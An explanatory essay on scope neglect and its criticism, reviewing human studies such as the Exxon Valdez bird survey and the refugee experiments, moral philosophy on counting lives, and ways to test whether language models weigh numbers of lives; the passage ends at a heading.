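# Do language models trained on both scope neglect and its criticism come to weigh numbers of lives?

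## Scope neglect, its critics, and how one model learns from both

Scope neglect is the habit of valuing an outcome with little regard to how many people or animals it affects. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing that contains both this habit and a long argument against it. Do the models come to weigh numbers of lives, or do they respond to one death much as they would to a thousand, as people often do?

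### Birds, refugees and a girl from Mali

The standard demonstration of scope neglect is a survey prompted by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected government trustees to price the damage by contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something that no market sells. The company hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test how reliable such answers were. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia what their households would pay to keep migrating waterfowl out of oil-filled ponds. Each shopper read only one figure for the number of birds that pond covers would save: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in all three groups, each with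 between 281 and 288 usable answers, and the team found no significant difference between them.

Increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average offer by a tenth. Economic theory holds that if something is worth paying for, more of it is worth more, though not necessarily in proportion, and these answers failed even that test. Exxon had an interest in this result, but Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the company put no pressure on the research. The team discarded 29 per cent of the bird answers as protests, outliers or non-numbers, and reports that the result held under other ways of cleaning the data. In the study's design, which psychologists call separate evaluation, no respondent saw two of the figures side by side, so none had a yardstick for judging whether 20,000 birds is a lot.

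With human lives the pattern has its own name. Psychophysical numbing is the fall in the value that people place on each further life as the number of lives at stake grows. The term borrows from psychophysics, the study of how sensation follows physical stimuli, where a common law has the form S = kN^β. Here N is the actual size of the stimulus, S is how large it feels, k is a constant, and the exponent β is usually below 1. At β = 0.5, a light four times as strong looks twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite an earlier experiment that put the exponent for the death tolls of wars at 0.32. On that figure a war with nine times the dead feels about twice as large. (They write three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.)

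In one of their own experiments, students compared two programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. Nearly all the students confirmed that the programmes would save the same number of people, but when asked directly just afterwards, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp. In another experiment, students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. They sent it 93 per cent of the time when the camp was small and 59 per cent of the time when it was large.

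In the third experiment, students said how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two thirds set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Among these students, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that kills 15,000 people a year, 60,000 for one that kills 160,000, and 100,000 for one that kills 290,000. But when the same students then saw three treatments side by side, with the lives saved by each, more than 60 per cent ranked them by that number.

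These well-known results have only partly replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, reran the first two experiments on 4,799 people across five data collections. Both reruns of the plane experiment showed numbing again, but in all three reruns of the first experiment people leaned towards the larger camp, the opposite of the original result.

The identifiable victim effect is a neighbouring pattern: people give more to a named, described person than to people whom only statistics describe. The experiments that made it famous come from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, who found that donors gave more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than after reading figures on food shortages that affected millions. (Teaching donors about the effect made them give less to Rokia and no more to the millions.)

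Here too researchers disagree about how much there is to explain. Raiyan (2026) reviews the human evidence in *Narrative over Numbers*, a study of the effect in language models. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments, found a Cohen's d of about 0.10 for single victims and close to zero for identified groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and by convention even 0.2 counts as small. Maier and colleagues then ran a large preregistered replication, in which identification explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in hypothetical donations, with an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as the only one on record for the 2007 study and marks it as failed.

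The dispute matters less for language models than one might expect, because a model learns from what people write, and charities write about named children whether or not doing so raises much money. Raiyan points out that the training text is full of humanitarian stories and appeals built this way. A model could therefore learn a strong identifiable victim effect from the writing of people who barely show the effect themselves.

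### The literature that counts

All this conflicts with a norm of counting lives, which holds that saving more lives is better and that choices should reflect how many more. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues put it as "a life is a life", meaning that saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100 in the same circumstances, however many others remain in danger. This is stricter than the economists' test in the bird study, which required only that the value go up.

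In 1987, a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, observe that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

In health economics, the argument about scope neglect usually concerns how much people would pay for a lower risk of death. When Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell varied the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, the amount people would pay to remove it rose from $3.78 to $15.23. Unlike the shoppers asked about birds, these people responded to the number, but a fourfold rise in payment for a 600-fold rise in risk is far from counting each death equally.

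The drinking-water figures reached a much wider audience through *Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky 2007), a short essay on the forum LessWrong. It became a staple of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The essay opens with the birds and the three dollar amounts, and offers two explanations. One is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that picture makes them feel, which is the same however many birds there are. The other is that people pay to feel they have done their duty, and the amount this takes doesn't depend on the birds. The essay then describes the refugee study and concludes that anyone who wants to be an effective altruist has to reason from the written numbers. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to it.

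One commenter disagreed with it, pointing out that $100 for ten swans cannot scale up to $1 million for 100,000 swans because the commenter does not have $1 million. The commenter suggested that people faced with a huge problem sensibly offer something like a fair share of the cost. That is a good reason not to expect households to pay in proportion to the size of a problem. It is a weaker defence of the Georgia shoppers, who could have afforded more than their median offer of $25, and it does not apply to the students with the plane, who were deciding how to spend an imaginary country's money.

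As training material, this literature matters because it keeps repeating the error in order to correct it. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024), published almost thirty years after the refugee experiments, still describes how people fiercely protect a life when it is the only one in danger and care less about it when it is one of many. A page of this kind contains a clear example of scope neglect and, a few lines later, criticism of it. A model predicts the page best if it predicts $88 after "$80, $78 and", which is the answer that ignores the number of birds, and an instruction to count the birds after "the moral".

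### Learning to predict both

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, they train it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, throughout a vast body of text. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

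This stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and reward the kinds of reply that score well. Post-training can change how a model treats numbers of lives, but it starts from what the model learned in the first stage.

The penalty in the first stage does not depend on whether the text is right. Each token counts the same, whether it comes from a fundraising letter or a cost-effectiveness report. The model lowers the penalty by working out from the text so far what sort of document it is, then predicting how that sort of document would continue. A continuation halfway between the letter and the report would be a poor prediction of both.

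Suppose that "analysts", who count lives, write 5 per cent of the relevant text, and "storytellers", who do not, write the other 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a well-trained base model will continue a prompt in the analysts' style equal the prior odds, 5 to 95, multiplied by how many times more likely the prompt is in analyst text than in storyteller text.

In this example, analysts wrote a twentieth of the corpus and storytellers wrote the rest, so the odds of an analyst-style continuation start at 5 to 95. If a prompt contains a table of costs per life saved, and such a passage is 200 times more likely in analyst text, the odds become 5 × 200 to 95, or 1,000 to 95, and 91 per cent of continuations will be analyst-style. If a prompt instead opens with a named child, and this is 10 times more likely in storyteller text, the odds become 5 to 950, and the analysts' share drops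 to about 0.5 per cent. The same model, with the same parameters, therefore usually takes the number of lives into account after the first prompt and almost never does after the second.

One change to the example worth trying is doubling the analysts' share of the corpus to 10 per cent. Another is adding a prompt that contains both the table and the child. If the two cues work independently, that prompt is 20 times more likely in analyst text.

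| Prompt (invented figures) | Analyst-style continuations if analysts write 5% of the text | If they write 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Table of costs per life | 91% | 96% |
| Named child | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Both together | 51% | 69% |

Doubling the amount of analyst writing makes little difference when the prompt already points clearly one way. It makes a large difference when the prompt is mixed, as it roughly is when a model has to choose between a described victim and a larger number of strangers. How often analysts retell the error also matters. If they quote stories about named children so often that such an opening is only twice as likely in storyteller text as in analyst text, the 0.5 per cent rises to 2.6 per cent, which is still very small.

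The example also shows how a model could endorse counting lives but not do it. A question about how a charity should set its priorities reads like the start of an analyst's essay, while a request to divide $5 after reading about a sick girl reads like an appeal. A model that followed these cues would defend counting when asked the question and neglect numbers when dividing the money, and both replies would be consistent with predicting how each kind of text continues.

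The arithmetic assumes that the model keeps the two kinds of writer separate. A real model might instead learn the analysts' rule and apply it to the named child as well, since a general rule can be a compact way to predict many pages. Post-training might also push it to answer as an analyst whatever the prompt looks like. Either would break the pattern in the table. Because neither would show up in an inventory of the training text, knowing what share of the corpus argues for counting lives is not enough to tell whether the model counts them.

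## How to test whether a model weighs numbers of lives

Researchers therefore have to work from a model's answers. They first have to decide what would count as weighing numbers of lives, and there are at least four possibilities.

Someone choosing between rescues might ignore the number of lives. They might use it only to break ties. They would then save 1,000 people rather than 10 if the rescues were otherwise equal, but anything that mattered more to them than saving 10 people would also matter more than saving 1,000. They might give larger numbers more weight, with each extra life adding less than the one before. Or they might give weight in proportion to the number of lives, so that saving 1,000 people counts a hundred times as much as saving 10.

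### Putting a figure on sensitivity

Scope elasticity places an answer on this scale. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, define it for payments as the percentage change in what people will pay divided by the percentage change in what they get. At an elasticity of 0.4, 10 per cent more of the good raises the payment by 4 per cent. For large steps it is convenient to use logarithms:

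elasticity = (ln W₂ − ln W₁) ÷ (ln N₂ − ln N₁)

Here N is the number affected and W is the weight, in dollars or any other measure that starts from zero. The result is 0 for complete neglect, 1 for proportional weighting, and above 1 if the weight grows faster than the number.

In the bird study, a hundred times as many birds raised the average payment from $80 to $88. The natural log of the payment ratio (0.095) divided by the natural log of the bird ratio (4.6) is about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the payment would take about 350 trillion times as many birds.

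In the drinking-water study, payment rose fourfold while the risk rose about 61-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.34. The results table of Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Towards Environmental Risks*, lists the smaller risk as 0.04 deaths a year per 100,000 people and the larger as 2.43. *Scope Insensitivity* misstates the smaller risk as 0.004 deaths, so it reports a 600-fold rise, which would give an elasticity of about 0.22.

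The essay offers these payments as an example of scope neglect. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) lists the same study among more than 30 that reject scope neglect. The tests Carson collected check whether payment rises at all, and he notes that they don't show how much it should rise. Both sources have a point, because the water payments do rise, but far less than proportionally.

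How the researchers asked also affected the results. They interviewed 237 people in Herrin, an Illinois town of about 10,000, where even the cut of 2.43 would save only about one life every four years. Each person valued three cuts in risk from one of two lists.

| | Smallest cut on the list | Middle cut | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list: deaths avoided per 100,000 a year | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
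| Average payment | $3.78 | $11.37 | $23.73 |
| Second list: deaths avoided per 100,000 a year | 2.43 | 4.43 | 8.93 |
| Average payment | $15.23 | $26.25 | $44.27 |

Comparing the two groups at the same place on their lists gives elasticities of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.33. Following one group along its own list gives higher elasticities, 0.52 for the first list and 0.82 for the second. The different ranges of risk may explain some of that gap, but not all of it. One group offered $23.73 for a cut of 1.33, the largest on its list, while the other offered only $15.23 for a cut of 2.43, the smallest on its list, so offers depended partly on a cut's place on the list. Carson and Mitchell think respondents bid strategically, raising their figure for the largest cut to encourage the authorities to supply it.

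Testers can easily ask the same model about each number in a separate conversation, so that no answer influences another, and repeat each question hundreds of times. If they instead list 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in one prompt, the answers may rise only because the model ranked the entries.

They can also create an elasticity by accident. Dugstad and colleagues found that researchers often analyze surveys on the assumption that each extra unit of a good adds the same value, which forces the elasticity to 1 whatever the respondents chose. Anyone who makes the same assumption by fitting a straight line to a model's answers will also find proportional weighting.

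An elasticity below 1 means that people would pay less per life for larger cuts in risk. Carson and Mitchell used a curve fitted to the Herrin answers to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together avoid one death. It was about $3.5 million for the smallest cut and $113,000 for the largest, in 1985 dollars. People would pay more in total for the largest cut, but only about a thirtieth as much per life.

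### What a choice can reveal

The simplest test is to have a model choose between saving 10 people for certain and saving 1,000 for certain. Choosing the 1,000 shows only that the model ranks saving 1,000 above saving 10. It would make the same choice under any rule that assigns more value to saving more lives, even if the thousandth life added only a millionth as much value as the first.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models forced choices of this kind, using 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. They describe each model's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the model prefers. They note that preferences determine such a function only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning that the numbers can change as long as their order stays the same.

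To get beyond order, they use the model's inconsistency. They ask each question several times, swapping the order of the options, and fit a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the spread around it, and Φ turns a gap between averages into a probability. A gap of one combined spread gives 84 per cent, and a gap of two gives about 98 per cent.

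Suppose a model chose 100 lives over 10 in 84 per cent of trials and 1,000 lives over 10 in 98 per cent, and that the spread in its valuations was the same for every option. The step in value from 10 to 100 lives would then be as large as the step from 100 to 1,000, which is logarithmic weighting. This inference assumes that the model's choices vary because the options are close in value. If they vary because the wording is confusing, the gaps don't measure differences in value. If the model picks the larger number every time, that comparison gives no upper limit on the gap. Logarithmic utilities fitted to models' choices depend on the same assumptions.

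A gamble gives more direct evidence of curvature. A tester can offer the model a choice between saving 200 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 10 or 1,000. The gamble saves (10 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 505 people on average, so a model that weights lives proportionally would take it. Under logarithmic weighting, the gamble is worth (ln 10 + ln 1,000) ÷ 2 = ln 100, the same as saving 100 people for certain, so a model that weights lives this way would refuse it.

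| Weight given to N lives | 10 or 1,000 for certain | The gamble is worth as much as saving | The gamble or 200 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for any N | No preference | Any number | No preference |
| ln N | 1,000 | 100 | 200 for certain |
| √N | 1,000 | About 300 | The gamble |
| N | 1,000 | 505 | The gamble |

A single gamble reveals little about how a model weighs numbers of lives, since a model would take this one under either a square-root rule or a proportional rule. Testers can learn more by raising the number of lives saved for certain until the model's choice changes. A change near 300 suggests a square-root rule, and one near 505 suggests a proportional rule.

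But a model might refuse the gamble for another reason. It could value each life equally and still be unwilling to accept an even chance of saving only 10. Under expected utility theory, which Mazeika and colleagues use as their standard for uncertain outcomes, a gamble's utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their chances. The theory has no separate term for caution, so a cautious chooser looks the same as one who gives each additional life less weight. One check is to offer the same odds with less at stake, such as an even chance of planting 10 or 1,000 seedlings against 200 for certain. A model that also refuses this gamble may simply favour certainty.

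The way a model splits a budget can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a dollar saves a hundred times as many lives in one programme as in another, and a tester asks a model to divide $100 between them. Weighing lives in proportion to their number means giving the better programme the whole $100, rather than splitting it $99 to $1, unless that programme's returns fall as it grows. If the model gives $9 to the weaker programme, it may be putting little weight on numbers, favouring fairness to both groups, or assuming that the better programme will run out of people it can reach cheaply. The tester has to rule out the last explanation by stating in the prompt how many lives each further dollar would save.

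Willingness to pay is even harder to interpret, because people have limited money. Dugstad and colleagues explain that ordinary economic preferences imply an elasticity between 0 and 1, possibly very close to 0. An elasticity of exactly 1 would mean that money and the good were perfect substitutes. Their survey on expanding renewable energy in Norway produced estimates from 0.13 to 0.58, which they consider plausible. So a low elasticity of willingness to pay does not prove that anyone ignored the number. A language model has no household budget, and when it names a dollar figure, it may be predicting what a person would say. Asking what a health ministry should spend at least removes personal budgets from the question.

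Larger programmes can also seem less believable. Carson describes a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they did not believe the complete plan would work. A model could likewise give less weight to a promise to save a million people because it seems unlikely to succeed, and a tester who did not ask about the chance of success would mistake this for numbing.

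### The number in need and the number helped

Most descriptions of a disaster include both how many people are in danger and how many of them a particular choice would help. Someone who counts lives needs to consider only the number helped. In the Rwandan experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues kept the number saved at 4,500 and changed only the size of the camp, so someone strictly counting lives should have had no preference. By that standard, the people in the later reruns who leaned towards the larger camp did no better than the students who leaned towards the smaller one.

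The number of people in need can still be evidence of how well a programme works. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 is a success rate of 41 per cent, while saving 4,500 out of 250,000 is a rate of under 2 per cent. Someone might reasonably guess that the first programme works better and could expand, so the wording of a test should rule out its expansion.

Donation questions are especially easy to misread. If $5 buys the same amount of food in a famine that threatens 3,000 people as in one that threatens 3 million, someone who would give $5 in both cases has not neglected anyone the money could have helped. A question that changes only the size of the crisis therefore cannot show scope neglect in the sense that matters here.

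The bird study has a related weakness. According to Carson, its questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Respondents who went by the percentages had little sign that the largest number was a hundred times the smallest.

A cleaner test for a model would vary the two numbers separately, with 100 or 10,000 people helped out of 10,000 or 1 million in danger. The test would present each of the four combinations in a separate conversation. If the model weighs the number of lives, its answers should change with the number helped and stay the same when only the number in danger changes.

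### Should the weight be proportional?

If saving a person is worth the same however many others are saved too, the weight of a rescue is proportional to the number of people saved. Other rules have the odd consequence that the total weight depends on how the rescues are grouped. For example, a square-root rule gives a single rescue of 1,000 people a weight of about 32. If the same people are saved in ten separate rescues of 100, each rescue has a weight of 10, for a total of 100, about three times as much.

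Another argument starts from the interests of the people in danger. If there are 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be among those rescued, the gamble described earlier gives each person a 5.05 per cent chance of being saved, and the certain option gives each a 2 per cent chance. Everyone who wants to live has reason to prefer the gamble, yet logarithmic weighting favours the certain option.

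The philosopher John Taurek rejected the starting point in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five people who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin. He argued in part that David could permissibly keep the drug if he owned it, which would be strange if the five deaths were a worse outcome that everyone had to avoid. He also held that losses do not add up across people, because each of the five would lose only their own life, as David would.

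Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He argued that David's permission to save himself shows that people may favour their own lives, but does not show that a stranger with the drug may ignore the numbers. In Parfit's view, equal concern for each person is the reason to count, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a reply that does not rely on adding losses together. When a rescuer must choose between two sides with one person on each, a coin toss seems fair. If a second person is added to one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the added person's presence has changed nothing, and that person can complain that their life counted for nothing. This is a good argument for saving the larger group, but it does not show that 1,000 lives should carry a hundred times the weight of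 10 against some other consideration.

Taurek's view also makes testing harder, because a model that followed it would choose 10 lives about as often as 1,000, as would a model that ignored the number. Asking for an explanation might separate the two, although a model's choices may not follow the principle it gives. Some philosophers prefer a lottery weighted by group size, which would save the 1,000 about 99 per cent of the time. A Thurstonian fit would treat this deliberate randomness as noise.

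On other views, numbers matter when deaths are weighed against deaths, but small harms can't add up to outweigh a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the rescuer must free him at once, however many people are watching. Alastair Norcross had argued the other way in *Comparing Harms* (1997), pointing out that societies accept speed limits high enough that some people die, for the convenience of many drivers. Refusing to trade one life for any number of headaches is a position in this dispute, and it is little evidence of how a model weighs 10 lives against 1,000.

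Giving priority to the worst off usually means giving each badly off person more weight, so 1,000 equally badly off people still count a hundred times as much as 10. The effects of number and priority are hard to separate only when one group is worse off than the other, for example when the smaller group consists of sick children.

The fairest first test is therefore lives against lives, among people of similar age and prospects. Almost everyone except Taurek agrees that the larger group should be saved, so a model's failure to choose it needs explaining. Views diverge on other comparisons, and any pass mark would favor some of those views over others. A tester who reports only the elasticity lets readers judge it by their own view. One group of survey researchers proposed treating any elasticity below 0.2 as implausible, but Dugstad and colleagues rejected the threshold because it had no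 clear basis in theory or evidence.

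## The case that models absorb the norm of counting lives

Some writers on AI think language models easily pick up human values from text. If they are right, a model might also pick up the norm of counting lives, and learn enough about scope neglect to avoid it.

### Learning values from text

Matthew Barnett defends the general claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post on LessWrong. He was arguing with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned for years that it would be hard to specify human values to a machine. In one of their thought experiments, someone wishes that their mother were further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally follows what people mean rather than what they literally say. He also thinks it can tell good outcomes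 from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, and that it states its judgments in text anyone can read.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, and he does not claim that it cares about good outcomes. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises, as a person's would.

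In *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that because almost everyone in a society shares and understands its values, those values cannot be very complex, and children must be able to learn them within a few years. Mikhail Samin quotes this passage in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) and objects that a machine can know what people want without adopting it as a goal. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that an AI might care about things that match human wishes during training but differ from them in new situations. For example, a model could weigh the number of lives when a question resembles the published refugee experiments but not when the same trade-off appears in a clinic's staffing plan.

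None of these passages discusses numbers of lives, so the argument about scope applies their general claim to a case it fits imperfectly. Barnett's standard is the judgement of ordinary people, not what they would conclude after ideal reflection. By that standard, a model that valued birds as the Georgia shoppers did would do well. Belrose and Pope's argument covers values that nearly everyone shares. Nearly everyone agrees that saving 1,000 people is better than saving 10, but far fewer agree that it is a hundred times better, which is why critics of scope neglect still have to argue for it.

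Optimism about scope therefore requires models to learn people's considered values as well as their everyday ones. The economist Scott Sumner comes closer to claiming this. According to *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), a blog post about his views, Sumner thinks that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. For example, an unaligned AI built by Nazis would empathise with Jews more than one aligned with Nazi values. The post's author finds this partly right, but suspects that it depends on the existence of contradictions.

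Scope neglect involves a contradiction, since many students in the refugee research judged treatments differently once they saw them side by side. A system that learned both judgments could detect the conflict and resolve it in favour of counting. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a related case for building AIs that revise their values in response to careful philosophical argument, but it does not establish whether training on text already produces such systems.

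### The argument applied to numbers of lives

For scope, the optimist's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To predict text well, a model has to learn both how people neglect numbers and how critics correct them.
2. The text shows which of the two is the mistake.
3. The correction is short and general, and different fields agree on it.
4. Post-training teaches the model to answer like an informed adviser.
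5. An informed adviser counts lives, so the model counts them when it gives advice.

Because of the training penalty, a model needs to learn both patterns, provided it is large enough and sees enough of each kind of text. A tester can easily check how well a given model has learned each pattern by asking it to guess the average answers in the bird survey and then to explain what an economist would find wrong with them.

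Critics also clearly label the mistake as a failure, calling it "neglect", "insensitivity" or "numbing". Taurek defended ignoring numbers as a principle for choosing whom to save, but his argument doesn't support sending a plane to one camp because that camp is small.

The problem is that critics label the examples they quote, but a charity's letter about a hungry girl comes without a note explaining the identifiable victim effect. To apply the lesson, the model has to generalise from the labelled examples to the letter. If it keeps the two apart, as in the example of analysts and storytellers, the labels make no difference to how it answers an appeal. Whether a given model makes the connection is another empirical question.

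The best argument that models learn to count lives is that the norm is simple. Predicting the corrected answer to a choice between rescues mostly requires knowing how many people each would help, whereas predicting how people actually answer requires many details, such as the size of the camp, the order of the questions and whether there is a photograph. Counting the people helped also improves predictions of text about cholera, oil spills and road accidents, so models should learn to do it in training.

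But "respond to the most vivid victim" is also a short rule that works across many pages. The fields also agree less than they seem to. Critics of scope neglect all want larger numbers to count for more, but only some want them to count in proportion. A model that learned only the shared view would choose 1,000 lives over 10, but its scope elasticity could be any positive number.

Whether post-training produces an informed adviser has to be tested on particular systems. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put seven questions about ethics and five classic dilemmas to eight commercial systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The systems answered much as an informed adviser would. They named the relevant philosophical traditions and tended to stress fairness, context and preventing harm. They often hedged before choosing, but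 most chose when pressed.

Knowing the research on scope neglect doesn't show that a model weighs numbers of lives when it gives advice. A doctor who knows the same research may still recommend the expensive treatment for the patient in the room. Neuman and colleagues also warn that models may give an idealised account of themselves, and that nobody outside the companies can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training in commercial systems. They suspect that the models' caution comes from post-training and their philosophical knowledge from pretraining.

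The remaining question is whether a model that knows the norm also follows it. Samin's objection applies here, although the test for scope is more modest than the one he has in mind. A model weighs numbers of lives if it gives larger numbers more weight across a wide range of choices, whatever is going on inside it, so a tester doesn't need to establish that it cares about anyone.

### What is right, what people do, and what a model would do

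The most direct evidence on that step comes from a study of whistleblowing. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, on short descriptions of someone witnessing a crime. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crime was fraud, burglary or assault, at one of four levels of severity.

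For each case, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. With several wordings of each case, this made 1,296 prompts, 432 for each of the three questions.

On average, the models called reporting right in more than 90 per cent of cases and said they would report in more than 90 per cent, but they predicted that people would report in only about half. When the researchers asked o3-mini about a burglar who was the witness's best friend, it answered that reporting him was right. When they asked what people do, it answered that they don't report, explaining that loyalty to a friend may override the impulse to report.

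The models represented ordinary behaviour and the norm separately, and their decisions stayed close to the norm, which is the pattern the optimistic case needs. If they had imitated the most common human response, they would have kept quiet about friends and family far more often. A model that treated scope neglect in the same way would predict that donors give about the same however many birds they could save, but would recommend saving the larger number.

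However, the study didn't test this, because it varied closeness and severity but never the number of victims. Its closest test of scope is the fraud cases, where a false expense claim grows from $20 to $20,000. The models reported more often as crimes became more serious. But they could only answer yes or no, and they already answered yes more than nine times in ten, so a thousandfold difference in the amount could barely change the results. A model could report both frauds every time and still give no weight to the sum involved.

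Reporting a crime is also an easy case because, as the study acknowledges, the approved answer is clear. In a choice between a described child and a larger number of strangers, compassion for the child conflicts with concern for the others, and people approve of both. A model that does what is right in the whistleblowing cases could choose either the child or the strangers, depending on which it treats as the moral answer.

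The study shows that the models' answers to the three questions differ, but it provides much less evidence about whether they predict human behaviour accurately. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and their judgements rose and fell with the models' predictions. However, the researchers describe asking them whether each crime should be reported, which is closer to the question about what is right than to the question about what people do.

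Not all models follow the norm so closely. The researchers repeated the test on four post-trained versions of OLMo, a family of open models. One version called reporting right in 84 per cent of cases and predicted that people would report in 11 per cent, but said it would itself report in 53 per cent, roughly midway between the two. If models treated numbers of lives the same way, they would neglect them less than people do but still fall well short of the principle they endorse.

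### Impartial concern and sacrifice

Researchers have more direct evidence about which principles models endorse. For *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measure impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone's good, whoever they are. One of these is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective charities could use it. The other four measure instrumental harm, or willingness to hurt someone for a greater good, such as letting innocent people die if this saves more people overall.

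The distinction is useful because "utilitarian" covers both attitudes, and a person can have one without the other. Someone might give half their income to strangers abroad but refuse to harm anybody, however many lives doing so would save.

The layout of a rating scale can affect models' answers, so the researchers used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked each question ten times with each version. They discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the answers varied too much to show a stable view. A sample of 282 people had averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm, and the averages were similar, at 3.88 and 3.38, in a survey of 15,420 people in Latin America. Ten of the 14 models with usable scores for impartial beneficence scored significantly higher than the 282 people, and nine of the 11 with usable scores for instrumental harm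 scored significantly lower.

Most of these models were more willing than people to endorse helping strangers, and less willing to endorse sacrificing someone. Comparing models from the same developer makes this result look less favorable to the optimist.

| Developer | Smaller or older model | Impartial beneficence | Larger or newer model | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 4.78 | GPT-4 | 3.64 |
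| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 |
| Meta | Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | Llama 3 70B | 4.01 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B | 5.58 | Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 |
| 01.AI | Yi 6B | 5.37 | Yi 34B | 4.63 |

In all six pairs, the larger or newer model scored lower on impartial concern. GPT-4 matched the human average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus fell below it. If models absorb the norm by getting better at predicting text, we would expect scores to rise. These models are now old, and six pairs are too few to establish the effect of size, but the result counts against the simple view that better models endorse impartial concern more strongly.

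This evidence counts less against the claim about numbers, because the statements hardly measure how a model weighs numbers of lives. A model could reject the charity statement as too demanding and still think that a health ministry should save 1,000 people rather than 10. It could also care about strangers as much as neighbours, yet give one stranger's death nearly the same weight as a thousand deaths. Low scores on instrumental harm don't indicate scope neglect either, since a rule against killing limits how lives may be saved without reducing how much 1,000 lives matter.

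Marraffini and colleagues also had GPT-4 draft further statements, which three experts in utilitarianism helped to cut down to 90. They got similar results on the nine models they tested with this set. Researchers were still using it in August 2026. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses it to measure how similar two models' moral views are, and prints six of the statements. One is that people should value the wellbeing of distant strangers as much as that of neighbours when allocating aid. Another is that betraying someone in a personal matter is permissible if it resolves a conflict endangering "many lives". A tester could turn the second statement into a test of scope by replacing "many" with 10 in one conversation and 1,000 in another.

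### When a model reacts too much to consequences

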